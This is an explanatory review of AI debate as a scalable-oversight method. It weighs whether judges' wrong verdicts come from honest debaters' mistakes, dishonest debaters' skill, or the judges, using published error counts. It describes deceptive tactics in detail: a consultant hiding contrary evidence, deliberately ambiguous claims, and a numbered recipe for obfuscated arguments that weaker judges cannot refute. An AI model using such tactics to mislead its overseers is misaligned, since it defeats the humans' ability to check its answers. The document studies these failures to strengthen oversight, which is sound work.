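# Honest Debater Mistakes as a Cause of Judge Error in AI Debate

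## How AI debate works and how a true answer can lose

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems on questions their supervisors could not settle alone. Two systems argue for opposing answers, and a judge, either a person or a weaker AI model, reads the exchange and picks an answer. The method is part of scalable oversight, the study of how to check systems that know more or can do more than whoever checks them.

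Researchers first tested debate as an aid to judges, but they now also use it to train models, with the judge's verdict as the reward. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) had one model write a solution to a mathematics problem as the generator, then attack it as the critic. A weaker model voted eight times on whether the solution was right. If six votes favored the solution, the generator received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. A wrong verdict during training does more harm than one wrong answer because it reinforces the bad solution and discourages accurate criticism of it.

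### The proposal and its central assumption

Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed debate in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as a way to train AI systems on tasks that people can neither demonstrate nor judge unaided. People can demonstrate an easy task. For a harder one, such as making an oddly built robot do a backflip, they can still say which attempt looks better. But some answers have flaws too subtle for a person to spot. A second system could point out those flaws, but its objections may also be flawed, and someone then has to check them. In debate, two systems keep raising objections to each other until the remaining dispute is small enough for a person to judge. Irving later told Quanta Magazine that debate began as a variant of Christiano's work on breaking complex questions into easier ones.

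"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of a debate about where to go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska. Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer, and a judge who stopped there would choose Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one side has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind. The judge sees only the single line of argument that two strong opponents chose to contest, not a full list of considerations for and against each place.

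AI debate depends on the assumption that it is harder for a debater to get away with a lie than for its opponent to expose it. Irving and colleagues call this their central claim and treat it as an empirical question to be settled separately for each setting. If it holds, the best way to win is to tell the truth convincingly, and self-play, in which copies of one model debate each other, should push the model towards doing that.

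Their arithmetic example shows why one might believe the claim. Alice states how many prime numbers there are up to about a million. The judge can test whether one number is prime but has no time to test them all. Bob thinks the total is false, so Alice must give separate counts for the lower and upper halves of the range. If the total is wrong, at least one of these counts must be wrong too. Bob names a half with a wrong count, Alice splits that half again, and after about twenty splits a single number remains, which the judge checks. The judge will catch a false total this way as long as Bob names a wrong half every time.

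Irving and colleagues use arguments of this kind to prove that, under perfect play, debate lets a judge with modest computing power settle a very large class of problems (PSPACE, roughly those a computer can solve with limited memory and unlimited time). The guarantee depends heavily on perfect play. If Bob even once challenges a half whose count was right, Alice can tell the truth at every later step, the last number will be correct, and the judge will accept a false total. The judge does nothing wrong, and Alice needs no cleverness beyond the original lie. Irving and colleagues hoped that debaters close to perfect play would sometimes miss arguments without setting out to mislead, though they admitted that this hope was "far from a solid argument". Even if they were right, an honest debater in the prime-counting game could still lose by missing one argument.

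### The experimental form

In the game as Irving and colleagues proposed it, neither debater has to lie, and both may give the same answer. Experimenters usually assign the answers instead. They pick a question with two candidate answers, one of which they know is correct, and give each debater one to defend. The debaters write arguments over several rounds, either simultaneously or in turn, and then the judge picks an answer. Irving and colleagues also assigned sides in their own experiment, reasoning that if an honest player can beat any liar, honesty is the best strategy.

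The honest debater is the one assigned the correct answer, and its opponent is the dishonest debater. These names refer to the assignment, not to motive. A model that believes the incorrect answer may argue for it as effectively as its opponent argues for the correct one, and *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) treats this as a threat to the premise of debate. An honest debater can also misread its evidence or say something false.

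Some newer experiments do not assign debaters a side. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one model proposes its own answer to a coding or logic problem, and a critic decides whether to agree. When they disagree, the honest debater is the critic if the proposed answer is wrong and the proposer if it is right. This matters when comparing studies, because a "weak honest debater" in an older experiment is a debater assigned to defend the correct answer, while in these newer ones it is often a checker that failed to find or explain a bug.

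### Hidden-text debate and consultancy

An experiment also needs a judge who knows less than the debaters. In 2018 AI systems were mostly weaker than people, so Irving and colleagues suggested giving the debaters information that the judge cannot see, as a substitute for better reasoning. In their first test, the hidden information was an image of a handwritten digit. Two players each claimed a digit and took turns revealing pixels to a small image classifier, which acted as judge. The classifier identified the digit 59.4% of the time from six randomly chosen pixels. When the two players chose the six pixels, the true digit won on 88.9% of the images.

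*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) applied the same idea to text, with people in every role, most of them from New York University's debate team. The questions came from the hard subset of QuALITY, a set of reading-comprehension questions about long passages. Questions in that subset are ones that most readers get wrong with 45 seconds of access to the passage but every reader gets right with unlimited time. The passages were science fiction stories averaging about 6,300 word-like units, and because the stories are invented, a judge can rarely guess the answer from general knowledge. Each question originally has four answers, and the experimenters kept the correct one and the wrong one that readers had most often picked as the best distractor.

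The debaters could read the whole story, but the judge could read only what they wrote. Each turn was limited to 750 characters, of which up to 250 could be quotations that the software marked as genuine. After each round the judge gave a probability for each answer and chose whether to continue. Judges tried to maximise a score of log₂(p) − 0.05t, where p is the judge's final probability for the correct answer and t is the number of times the judge asked for another round. A judge who stops immediately at fifty-fifty scores −1, while one who asks for three more rounds and becomes certain of the correct answer scores −0.15. The small penalty per round keeps the debaters from eventually quoting the entire story, but it also puts some pressure on the judge to stop early.

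Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, ran the same kind of debate between language models, with people and other models as judges. Each debate lasted three rounds, and arguments could not exceed 150 words. Their debaters, too, had a tool that marked a quotation as verified if it matched the text. Khan and colleagues point out that without this tool, the dishonest debater could make up a different story in which its answer was correct, and the judge could not tell. Because both debaters can get verified quotations only from the same text, much of the contest is about which sentences the judge sees.

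Both studies compare debate with consultancy, in which one expert argues for an assigned answer, the judge asks questions, and nobody argues back. The consultant defends the wrong answer half the time. Michael and colleagues meant it as a worst case of the usual way of training chatbots, in which people rate a model's answers. If the raters cannot tell true from false, the model learns to sound right. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* that consultancy sets a rather low bar, since a consultant with even odds of arguing for the wrong answer is a poor adviser by design. They therefore also compared debate with a judge who answers without help, and debate beats that baseline less consistently than it beats consultancy.

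### Two kinds of gap between debater and judge

A debater can have an advantage over the judge because it has information the judge lacks, or because it reasons better from information they share. Hidden-text debate creates a gap in information but not in reasoning. Khan and colleagues list this among their limitations, and the worry about future AI systems mostly concerns the reasoning gap. For example, an engineer may be able to see all of a program's code and still be unable to tell whether it is safe.

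Kenton, Siegel and colleagues ran debates with both an information gap and a reasoning gap between debaters and judge. In three of their nine tasks, the debaters could read an article that the judge could not. In the other six, which covered mathematics, logic, science questions and questions about images, the judge saw everything the debaters saw but was, in most pairings, a weaker model. Elasky and colleagues also work with the reasoning gap, as do Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026). In their paper, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, a strong model debated little-known scientific and technological developments before lay people and weaker models, with no hidden text.

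The kind of gap between the debaters and the judge affects what an honest debater's mistake looks like and how it can be recognised. If the judge cannot read the story, they have no way to recover a sentence that the honest debater fails to quote. An analyst can later read the story, find the sentence and say with some confidence that a better debater would have used it. When the judge can see the whole problem, a flaw that the honest debater overlooks is one that the judge has overlooked too. Identifying the mistake is then harder, because the analyst has to imagine an argument that would have persuaded that particular judge. Judges do seem to rely more on the debaters when text is hidden. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues found that differences in debater strength showed up more clearly in tasks with a hidden article than in those without one. A count of honest mistakes from hidden-text debates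 may therefore overstate their share of judge errors elsewhere.

### Where a wrong verdict starts

A wrong verdict, in which the judge picks the incorrect answer, can begin in four places.

The honest debater may have argued badly. It may have left out the decisive quotation, claimed more than its evidence supports, ignored the opponent's best point, or used up its word limit on a minor point. An honest mistake here means something a better advocate with the same information would have done differently, so some losses that look similar don't count. In the digit experiment, most of the successful lies persuaded the classifier that it was looking at an 8 or a 9. The players could reveal only inked pixels, so an honest player could not point to the blank spot that would have proved the digit was not an 8. Irving and colleagues think this rule probably explains the pattern, and if so, better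 play would not have won those games.

Overclaiming is damaging because it can turn the judge against the debater. Michael and colleagues did not tell their judges to punish lies heavily, but the judges usually did so when they caught a debater in an obvious one. Honest debaters risk the same reaction. One lied on purpose, thinking it the better tactic, and another misread part of the story.

A true answer can lose because the dishonest debater argued well. It can choose genuine quotations that mislead out of context, or offer a reading of the story that fits all the evidence presented but is false. In the extreme case, it can efficiently produce a false argument that its opponent cannot efficiently refute, a problem that *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) calls a major obstacle for the theory of debate.

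The judge may have erred despite hearing a sound case. Judges miss clear arguments and stop too early, and Khan and colleagues found that model judges prefer longer arguments even when they are worse. Judges may also have prior opinions about the topic. Irving and colleagues worried in 2018 that people would simply keep their existing beliefs, and Carro and colleagues designed their experiment around that concern, with about half of their judges starting from a false belief about the topic.

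Finally, the question may rest on a false assumption, or the answer marked correct may be arguable or wrong. Michael and colleagues had debaters rate the correctness of the official answer after each debate. The debaters rated it totally ambiguous 10% of the time and leaning towards incorrect, or worse, another 3%. From these ratings, the researchers estimated that even an ideal judge would agree with the answer key only about 92.5% of the time. Some verdicts scored as wrong are therefore disagreements with the person who wrote the question.

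Each source of error calls for a different fix. If honest debaters argue badly, developers can train better debaters or give them more room to argue. If dishonest debaters are too good, more training may not help, because self-play strengthens both sides, so the rules have to make misleading arguments harder to sustain. A weak judge needs to be trained, joined by other judges, or replaced, and a bad question needs to be deleted. Confusing these sources can do harm, because a developer who blames the debaters for the judge's weakness will keep training them to win that judge's approval, and part of what they learn will be how to exploit the weakness.

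Leaving bad questions aside, there are three views of what causes most wrong verdicts. The first is that the honest debater makes mistakes, so verdicts should improve as debaters do. The second is that a skilled dishonest debater can build a false case that even a good advocate cannot refute within the limits of the debate. The third is that the judge is at fault, and would get many of these debates wrong however well the honest side argued.

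## The view that honest mistakes are the main cause

People who blame the honest debater for most wrong verdicts make two claims. The first is that in most of the debates judges have got wrong so far, the honest debater had what it needed to win and failed to use it. The second is that such losses will become rarer as debaters improve. Someone who accepts both claims won't count a wrong verdict as evidence against debate itself.

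Khan and colleagues make the first claim most strongly, calling the language models that debated in their experiments the bottleneck for judge accuracy. Michael and colleagues are more cautious about what caused past errors, since they also blame judges for many of them. But they state the forecast most plainly, writing that losses from the honest debater's mistakes "should go away with increased skill".

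### Why honest mistakes might fade

The argument is clearest for hidden-text debate. In both studies, careful readers could answer the questions from the story, so the honest debater had enough material to support its answer, and the dishonest debater couldn't add facts to the text. If the judge still picked the wrong answer, the honest debater could probably have made a better case.

A dishonest consultant can leave out a passage in the story that proves their answer wrong. The judge can ask whether the story contains anything that counts against the answer, and the consultant can say no. Participants in the study by Michael and colleagues came to recommend this tactic when they met to review sessions that had gone wrong. Khan and colleagues point out that when no contrary evidence appears, the judge can't tell whether none exists or the consultant is hiding it.

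In a debate, leaving the passage out achieves little if the opponent quotes it, so the judge misses it only when the honest debater also fails to bring it up. In consultancy, the judge may miss the same passage because a dishonest consultant hid it. More skilled dishonest consultants should therefore hide more evidence from the judge, while more skilled honest debaters should leave less of it hidden. For this reason, both teams report the errors in debate alongside the errors in consultancy, and they think the comparison matters more than either figure alone.

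The forecast depends on debaters getting better at finding and presenting the right evidence as models improve, and on the dishonest side's own improvement not cancelling that gain. It doesn't require debaters to become more honest or judges to become wiser. Michael and colleagues expect dishonest debaters to get better too, and say that only further experiments can show how verdicts change when both sides improve.

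### The count from human debates

Michael and colleagues collected their data between February and August 2023. Nineteen people acted as both debaters and judges. Twelve were undergraduates on the university's debate team with at least a year of competitive experience, six belonged to the research team, and one was a master's student who had spent six years studying Jewish legal reasoning. The researchers used trained debaters to approximate future AI systems because the models of the time argued poorly.

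The researchers ran 154 debates and 96 consultancies with human experts, and another 87 debates and 76 consultancies with GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, as the experts. All the judges were human. With human experts, judges picked the correct answer in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies, a difference that is barely statistically significant (p = 0.04). Debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds compared with 4.0 for consultancies, and judges saw less of the story in them (3.5% compared with 5.8%). Human consultants who argued for the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time.

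In the sessions with GPT-4, by contrast, judges were right about as often in debates (78%) as in consultancies (80%). GPT-4 was such a poor liar that judges did better when it argued for the wrong answer (87%) than when it argued for the right one (74%). Michael and colleagues think that judges could tell which side GPT-4 was on when they caught it in a clumsy lie, but were left in doubt when it was honest but unconvincing.

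If we treat the human experts as more skilled versions of the GPT-4 experts, judge accuracy rose with skill in debate, from 78% to 84%, and fell with skill in consultancy, from 80% to 74%, as the argument about hidden evidence predicts. The people were also better at the skills an honest debater needs. In each round of debate, the two human debaters together quoted 362 characters of new text from the story, while the two GPT-4 debaters quoted only 127. Over a third of what GPT-4 quoted in debates repeated earlier quotations, compared with 3% for people. Judges rated people 2.5 out of 5 for how well they responded to their opponents, and GPT-4 1.6.

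The support is weak, however. The six-point rise in debate accuracy is not statistically significant. The researchers also added consultancy only in June and GPT-4 in July, while the pool of participants kept changing, so the conditions differ in more than the skill of the experts. The gap between human debate and human consultancy remained barely significant (p = 0.0487) when Michael and colleagues accounted for differences between individual judges.

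To find out why judges went wrong, four of the paper's authors, all of whom had also debated and judged in the experiment, gave one or more error tags to every human debate and consultancy that ended in a wrong verdict. They had the feedback forms that participants filled in after each session, with ratings and written comments. Because one verdict could carry several tags, the percentages add up to far more than 100. The published figures fit a total of 24 lost debates, so each debate changes a percentage by about four points.

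The most common tag in lost debates, at 46%, was poor use of evidence by the honest debater, meaning it didn't present important evidence when the debate called for it. In 21%, the tag was lack of clash, meaning the honest debater failed to respond to its opponent. In 8%, it said something false and got caught, and in 4%, the debate was hard to follow even for an attentive judge. The most common tag in lost consultancies, at 52%, was that the judge failed to extract key evidence from a dishonest consultant. An honest consultant used evidence poorly in only 20%.

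The choice of questions may have made it especially hard to use evidence well. Michael and colleagues left out questions that readers had marked as needing only a sentence or two of context, because one quotation might have settled them. Honest debaters therefore often had to choose several passages and connect them within the quotation limit. Michael and colleagues find the 46% encouraging because if even trained debaters missed available evidence, more skilled debaters could do better, and judges would be right more often.

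But the same researchers tagged 38% of the lost debates for judge inattentiveness, meaning the judge missed a clear argument that the honest debater made. In 25%, the judge stopped after a single round. The honest debater's poor use of evidence was the most frequent tag in this study, but that doesn't show it caused most of the wrong verdicts. Michael and colleagues don't claim that it did, and they expect better judge training and stronger debaters each to remove some of the errors.

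### The count from model debates

Khan and colleagues make the stronger claim and have more data. Their debaters were copies of GPT-4-Turbo, a late-2023 version of GPT-4, improved by best-of-16 sampling. The model wrote 16 drafts of each argument, and a second copy, acting as a preference model, chose the one it rated most persuasive to a judge.

They recruited 30 judges through an annotation company and kept 21 after a training and testing phase. They selected judges for their agreement with the other judges and the quality of their written explanations, to avoid favoring people who already knew the answers. The judges worked through 47 questions in four arrangements, with debate and consultancy each in a static and an interactive form. In the static form they read a finished transcript, and in the interactive form they could also question the models between rounds. They got no feedback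 on their answers during this phase, unlike the judges in the earlier study, who learned the correct answer after each session.

Judges were right in 88% of debates and 78% of consultancies. People who saw only the question and the two answers were right 60% of the time. Judges who could question the debaters were no more accurate than judges who only read the transcript. This surprised the researchers, because questions should let a judge steer the debate towards whatever is still unclear.

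Judges got 161 of 953 judgments wrong, erring in 12% of debates and 22% of consultancies. For each wrong judgment, Khan and colleagues read the transcript, the judge's explanation and the relevant parts of the story, and tagged whatever had contributed to the error. The explanations are a useful addition because they record what the judge thought was decisive. Many of the tags match those of Michael and colleagues, and a judgment could again have several. The percentages for debate are consistent with a total of 57 wrong judgments.

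The table shows the share of wrong debate verdicts that received each tag in the two studies, one with human debaters in 2023 and one with model debaters in 2024. A dash means the researchers had no such tag.

| Where the error lies | Error tag | Human debaters (2023) | Model debaters (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest debater | Poor use of evidence | 46% | 67% |
| Honest debater | Lack of clash with the opponent | 21% | 26% |
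| Honest debater | Says something false and gets exposed | 8% | — |
| Honest debater | Debate hard to follow | 4% | 9% |
| Honest debater | Judge's concern not addressed | — | 5% |
| Honest debater | Uses unverified quotations | — | 0% |
| Judge | Inattentive | 38% | 25% |
| Judge | Misled by intuition | 29% | 5% |
| Judge | Ends debate after one round | 25% | — |
| Judge | Misreads the question | 17% | — |
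| Judge | Decides on superficial behavior | 13% | — |
| Judge | Ends debate right after changing sides | 8% | — |
| Judge | Persuaded by rhetoric | 8% | — |
| Judge | Chooses the wrong answer by accident | — | 4% |
| Judge | Makes an invalid leap of logic | — | 2% |
| Question | False premise or wrong official answer | 13% | — |
| Question | Turns on slight differences in meaning | 8% | — |
| Question | Answer hard to show by quotation | — | 26% |
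| Question | Answer only implicit in the text | 4% | 14% |

In consultancy, Khan and colleagues found that 74% of the wrong judgments involved a judge who couldn't extract key evidence from the dishonest consultant. Another 14% involved a judge who went along with a dishonest consultant that had offered no plausible evidence. An honest consultant's poor choice of quotations contributed to only 13%.

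The rise from 46% to 67% may not mean that weaker debaters make more honest mistakes. Khan and colleagues used only questions that readers had rated unambiguous, and they fixed the length of the debate, so judges couldn't stop early. This removed two other causes of error, so the remaining causes account for a larger share of the losses. Losses from poor use of evidence by the honest side make up roughly 7% of all debates in the first study and 8% in the second.

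### Why Khan and colleagues call the debaters the bottleneck

Calling the debaters the bottleneck means that better arguments would have improved the same judges' accuracy more than any other change would have. Khan and colleagues base this claim on the tags and on what they saw in the transcripts. Honest debaters often failed to choose a quotation from the story that clearly proved the correct answer or disproved something the opponent had said. They also commonly repeated quotations from earlier rounds when they could have shown the judge something new.

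Other results from the same study make it plausible that quotations matter this much. Of the 16 judges who answered a survey partway through the project, 81% said they relied mostly on quotations. In a separate test with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, accuracy was lowest when debaters could only argue, higher when they could argue and quote, and highest when they could only quote. The story itself seems to favor the honest side, and the judge is more likely to answer correctly after seeing more of the relevant passages.

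Better models also seem to choose quotations better. Among the models that Khan and colleagues compared, the more persuasive debaters used more verified quotations and longer ones, while the weaker debaters more often repeated quotations or made them up. Human judges were less accurate when the researchers replaced GPT-4-Turbo with two less persuasive models, although the questions were also different. This relationship may not continue as debaters improve, but so far it fits the forecast.

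Khan and colleagues found that adding rounds to a debate did not make model judges more accurate, and that weaker judges got worse after the second round. They suspect that the dishonest debater gains from the extra rounds because the honest one has already failed to find the best quotations. They believe a debater with better recall of the text would reduce this decline. If an honest debater with near-perfect recall still did worse in the later rounds, that would count against their explanation.

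The inference has problems, some of which come from the paper's own results. The test in which debaters could only quote shows that free argument helps the dishonest side, so a skilled liar's prose causes some of the errors that taggers attributed to the honest debater's choice of quotations. Of the wrong judgments in debate, 26% were tagged as having answers that are hard to demonstrate by quotation, and 14% as having answers that the text only implies. A better advocate might have won some of these, but they aren't clear cases of a missed quotation. When a tagger finds a better quotation in the story, that shows a better argument was available. The judge might still not have accepted it, since a judge who overlooked one quotation might have overlooked another.

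Even with these deductions, the case that honest mistakes are the main cause is stronger here than in the study with human debaters. Two thirds of the lost debates involved a poor choice of evidence, while the judge's most common fault appeared in a quarter. It is reasonable to think that improving the debaters was the most promising way to improve the verdicts when model debaters of early 2024 read short stories on behalf of careful human judges.

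### Counts since 2024

Both counts come from debates by students and by models that developers have long since replaced, and a share of errors measured on GPT-4-Turbo may not hold for its successors. A search of preprints from 2025 and 2026 found no newer count of honest debaters' mistakes in debates with assigned answers, though one may exist. Researchers still rely on the old figures. For example, *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), a paper on how people can check a model's claims through conversation, cites the 2023 study for the point that many errors in consultancy arise because the consultant obscures the evidence.

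The nearest recent equivalent is a study by Elasky and colleagues, whose debates have a proposer and a critic instead of two assigned sides. They tested five pairs of models, each with a stronger model as proposer and critic and a weaker one as judge. A program could check every proposed answer, so they could count exactly how often the critic and the judge were wrong. When the proposed answer is wrong, the critic's worst mistake is to agree with it, which happened in 7% to 20% of debates, depending on the pair. Critics invented a flaw in a correct answer less often, in 1% to 11% of debates.

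In three of the five pairs, debate made the judge more accurate than consultancy did. In those three, the judge accepted wrong answers about as often as the critic did:

| Debaters and judge | Task | Critic agrees with a wrong answer | Judge accepts a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged by Gemini 3 Flash | Logic puzzles | 8.3% | 8.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, judged by Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic puzzles | 20.2% | 18.5% |
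| Qwen3.5-122B, judged by Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 7.2% | 8.7% |

This is the best recent support for the view that honest mistakes are the main cause. The judge seems to have done about as well as the critic allowed, and a critic that noticed more flaws would presumably have led to fewer wrong verdicts. The figures don't prove that the two kinds of error occurred in the same debates, though the close match suggests that many did. The mistake also differs from those in the older studies, where the honest debater knew which answer to defend but defended it badly. When a critic agrees with a wrong answer, nobody argues for the right one.

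To study how the critics went wrong, Elasky and colleagues also had Claude Opus, an Anthropic model, read transcripts and fill in a questionnaire about each one. No human checked its labels. In 85% to 100% of the cases where a critic agreed with a wrong answer, Claude Opus judged that the critic had accepted the proposer's framing of the problem when it should have gone back to the problem itself. For example, a logic puzzle may require a solver to work out a rule from a few examples and apply it to a new grid. A critic that takes the proposer's rule as given can check every step of its application without checking whether the rule is right.

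Responding to the opponent mattered much less in this setting. Elasky and colleagues compared full debates with debates that stopped after the opening statements. In the three pairs where debate helped, the judge reached the same verdict in both versions on 94% to 99% of questions, and nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's first statement. Researchers in the older studies tagged lack of clash in a fifth to a quarter of lost debates, which might suggest that rebuttals would help more than they did here. The two settings differ too much to treat this result as a refutation, since a judge who can see the whole problem needs a second exchange less than one who depends on quotations.

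In the other two pairs, debate did not help. The critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked less on its own once a critic had spoken. Better criticism might not have helped a judge that treated it as an opinion to summarize.

*M3MAD-Bench* (2026) tests a different kind of debate, in which several models discuss a question and a final step selects an answer. It reports a manual review of 100 failures, attributing 65% to models reinforcing one another's false assumptions and 17% to the final step overlooking a correct answer that came up in discussion. No model in these systems is assigned to defend the correct answer, so neither figure measures honest mistakes in the sense used here.

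The forecast that wrong verdicts will decline as debaters improve is harder to check, because few experiments have tested much stronger debaters with human judges. Carro and colleagues did so in 2026, using two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, a far more capable model than GPT-4-Turbo. Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it, while judges who talked to a single consultant did not improve. The judges who saw debates still chose the wrong answer in 42% of cases, compared with 12% in the debates that Khan and colleagues ran with a weaker model.

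Much of that gap must come from the design, which had many misinformed judges, a limit of 100 words per turn and no verified quotations. The main results don't separate the honest debater's mistakes from other causes, so Claude Opus 4.5 may have argued badly for the truth in many of the debates it lost. Anyone who holds that honest mistakes are the main cause would have to show that it did, or else accept that a very capable honest debater can still lose often when the judge starts out believing the false answer.

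## The view that dishonest skill is the main cause

Judges may also pick the wrong answer because the debater defending it argued well. On this view, the honest debater often loses to a false case that no debater of similar ability could have refuted within the limits of the debate.

The error counts from 2023 and 2024 contain little direct evidence for this view. Its supporters can answer that those experiments were unlikely to produce any, because the dishonest debaters were probably weak and a story of a few thousand words leaves few places to hide a false step.

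### Weak liars in the experiments

Michael and colleagues raise the first of these points against their own results. They write that the dishonest debater may have strong strategies that would make debate fail even if both sides played as well as possible, and that their human debaters may have failed to discover them or given up too early. If so, the judges' 84% accuracy came partly from mistakes on the dishonest side.

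A dishonest debater's mistakes are hard to spot in a transcript. When an honest debater loses, an analyst can reread the story and look for the quotation it should have used. To show that a dishonest debater played badly, the analyst has to invent a better lie, then guess whether the judge would have believed it and the honest debater would have failed to answer it. The researchers also tagged only wrong verdicts. A dishonest debater's blunders usually lead to correct verdicts, so most of them would be in the roughly 130 untagged human debates.

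The consultancy results give some idea of how much dishonest skill can vary. When defending the wrong answer, human consultants deceived the judge 40% of the time and GPT-4 only 13%, a gap of 27 percentage points. Judges were right 74% of the time with an honest GPT-4. The published figures imply about 88% with honest human consultants, a smaller gap of about 14 points, if the researchers split the sessions evenly between right and wrong answers.

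These numbers are rough, since each group had perhaps 40 to 50 sessions, but they fit the idea that the AI systems of 2023 had more to learn about lying than about defending the truth. Michael and colleagues suspect that this is partly because chatbots are trained to be helpful and honest. They warn against using only such models as debaters, since successful lies might then appear only once models are much more capable, when honest debaters would have had no practice against them.

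Khan and colleagues found the same weakness in the models of early 2024, whose debaters and consultants often conceded when they had to argue for the incorrect answer. A debater that concedes gives its opponent the win, even if the opponent argued poorly. To reduce the problem, the researchers revised their prompts and paired each correct answer with the most tempting wrong one, which a model could often defend from the story. They also found that consultants with wrong answers gained more than consultants with right answers when a preference model picked the most persuasive of several drafts. They explain that models already argue well for correct answers, and that picking among drafts lets them explore deceptive approaches. In debate, the same method helped the honest side more, so the consultancy result is evidence that models have room to improve at lying, but it doesn't show that better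 liars would win debates.

Newer models may share this weakness. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) found that debaters argue more persuasively for what they already believe. A model that knows the right answer but has to defend the wrong one may therefore argue below its ability. Khan and colleagues say it is unclear whether debate would suit models that set out to deceive. A debater could also become better at deceiving judges without presenting better evidence. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues found that rhetoric that plays on judges' biases can draw verdicts towards whichever side uses it.

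### What weak lying does to the error counts

Weak play by dishonest debaters is a confound. Judges might reach correct verdicts at a high rate because truth is easier to defend than falsehood, or only because nobody in the experiment was good at defending falsehood. In either case, the reported accuracy probably overestimates how accurate judges would be in debates with stronger liars.

A more skilled dishonest debater can cause more wrong verdicts even when a better honest debater could have prevented most of them. Suppose that in 100 debates the honest debater leaves out its best quotation 30 times, and a weak opponent exploits ten of these omissions. There are then ten wrong verdicts, all involving an honest mistake. Now suppose that a stronger opponent exploits 25 of the omissions and also wins five debates with a false case that nobody could have refuted. Wrong verdicts have tripled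 because of the dishonest debater's skill, yet a better honest debater could still have won 25 of the 30. Tests against weak opponents can therefore miss both the honest mistakes that a stronger opponent would exploit and the false cases that nobody could refute.

So the weakness of past liars doesn't by itself show that dishonest skill is the main cause. Showing that would require finding false cases that beat a good advocate. Michael and colleagues compare debate with courts, where critics complain that the result depends on which side has the craftier lawyer, and they suggest that using identical models on both sides could remove such differences. But a false case could still beat an equally skilled opponent, because finding the flaw in an argument may take far more work than putting it there.

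### Obfuscated arguments

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano described a kind of false argument with this property. They had tested debate at OpenAI with human debaters and judges, mostly on simple but counterintuitive physics questions, such as ones about an iceberg, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. To find judges who reasoned carefully but knew little physics, they required each judge to answer all five questions on a critical reasoning test correctly and get at least one easy physics question wrong.

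Debaters with the wrong answer found several ways to win. They avoided precise answers and steered the debate away from weak points. They made ambiguous statements and later claimed whichever meaning suited them, or made claims that were each true but misleading together. Barnes and Christiano changed the rules to counter each tactic. For example, debaters had to break their arguments into explicit claims, and an opponent could question a debater's teammate who had seen the debate only up to the disputed statement. If the debater had left the meaning vague, the teammate was likely to give an answer that didn't fit the later argument.

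They had no fix for one tactic, the obfuscated argument. This is a long argument that both debaters know is wrong, even though neither can point to the faulty step. A debater can build one as follows.

1. Start with the false claim that needs defending.
2. Choose a related statement that has about an even chance of being true and would support the claim if it were.
3. Argue that the statement is true and that it implies the claim.
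4. If the opponent disputes either of these, defend it in the same way, with another statement that has an even chance of being true.

The two arguments in the third step can't both be right, because together they would prove something false. Either the statement is false and the first argument fails, or the statement is true and doesn't imply the claim. The honest debater can work this out and still not know which argument to attack, because neither debater knows whether the statement is true.

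Each round doubles the number of steps, and in the strict logical version exactly one step is wrong however many rounds there are. After ten rounds the argument has 1,024 steps. Each is about 99.9% likely to be correct, yet the conclusion is certainly false. A judge who checks one step at random will find nothing wrong 1,023 times out of 1,024. An honest debater who must choose which half to dispute each round can only guess, and will reach the faulty step once in 1,024 debates. Checking 100 steps would find the flaw only about 10% of the time.

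The prime-counting game that Irving and colleagues used to defend debate has the same halving structure, but in that game the honest player can work out which half has the wrong total. With an obfuscated argument, the honest player can't work out which part contains the error.

Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a number so large that nobody has found its factors. A quick mathematical test shows that it is not prime but doesn't reveal the factors. A dishonest debater who says the number is prime can pick some value and claim that there are no factors below it and none above it. At least one claim must be false. If the honest debater could always tell which, it could repeat the process to factor the number, and much encryption depends on that being too hard to do.

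Barnes and Christiano didn't think this example would cause trouble in a real debate. The honest debater could explain to the judge that finding factors is much harder than checking the proof behind the test. Failure to find a flaw would then count much more in favor of the honest argument than the dishonest one. But they believed they could build obfuscated arguments for every physics question they had been studying, and they saw no clear way to tell those false arguments from sound ones.

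Sound arguments on hard questions can also be long, with many steps that all need to hold. A dishonest debater can therefore claim that a sound argument must contain an error somewhere, though nobody can say where. The judge sees nearly the same exchange whether the argument is sound or flawed, because one side asks the judge to trust a long argument and the other warns of a hidden flaw. Barnes and Christiano laid out two honest arguments step by step and reached around 30 steps with less than half the argument expanded. The largest disagreement over any of the final steps was between probabilities of almost 100% and 96%. The judge would often have needed to be at least 99% sure of a step to side with the honest debater, which they thought was probably unreasonable to expect.

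An expert may have good reasons to distrust an obfuscated argument but be unable to pass them on. A physicist who has solved hundreds of problems may sense, perhaps reliably, that an approach will get messy, but a lay judge can't check that feeling. The debaters also can't always write out every step in terms the judge understands. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) points out that a version of an argument that a person can check may be too long for an AI system to produce, even when the system's own reasoning is short. Debaters then have to explore one path through the full argument, which gives the dishonest debater a chance to hide a flaw elsewhere.

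### The difference between a mistake and a limit

When an honest debater loses to an obfuscated argument, the loss is due to a limit on what honest debaters can do, not a mistake in the sense used here. The debater can say at best that each step has a small chance of being wrong, and a better debater with the same information and computing power could say nothing stronger. By contrast, a debater who overlooks a decisive sentence in a short story has made a mistake, because it could have found the sentence.

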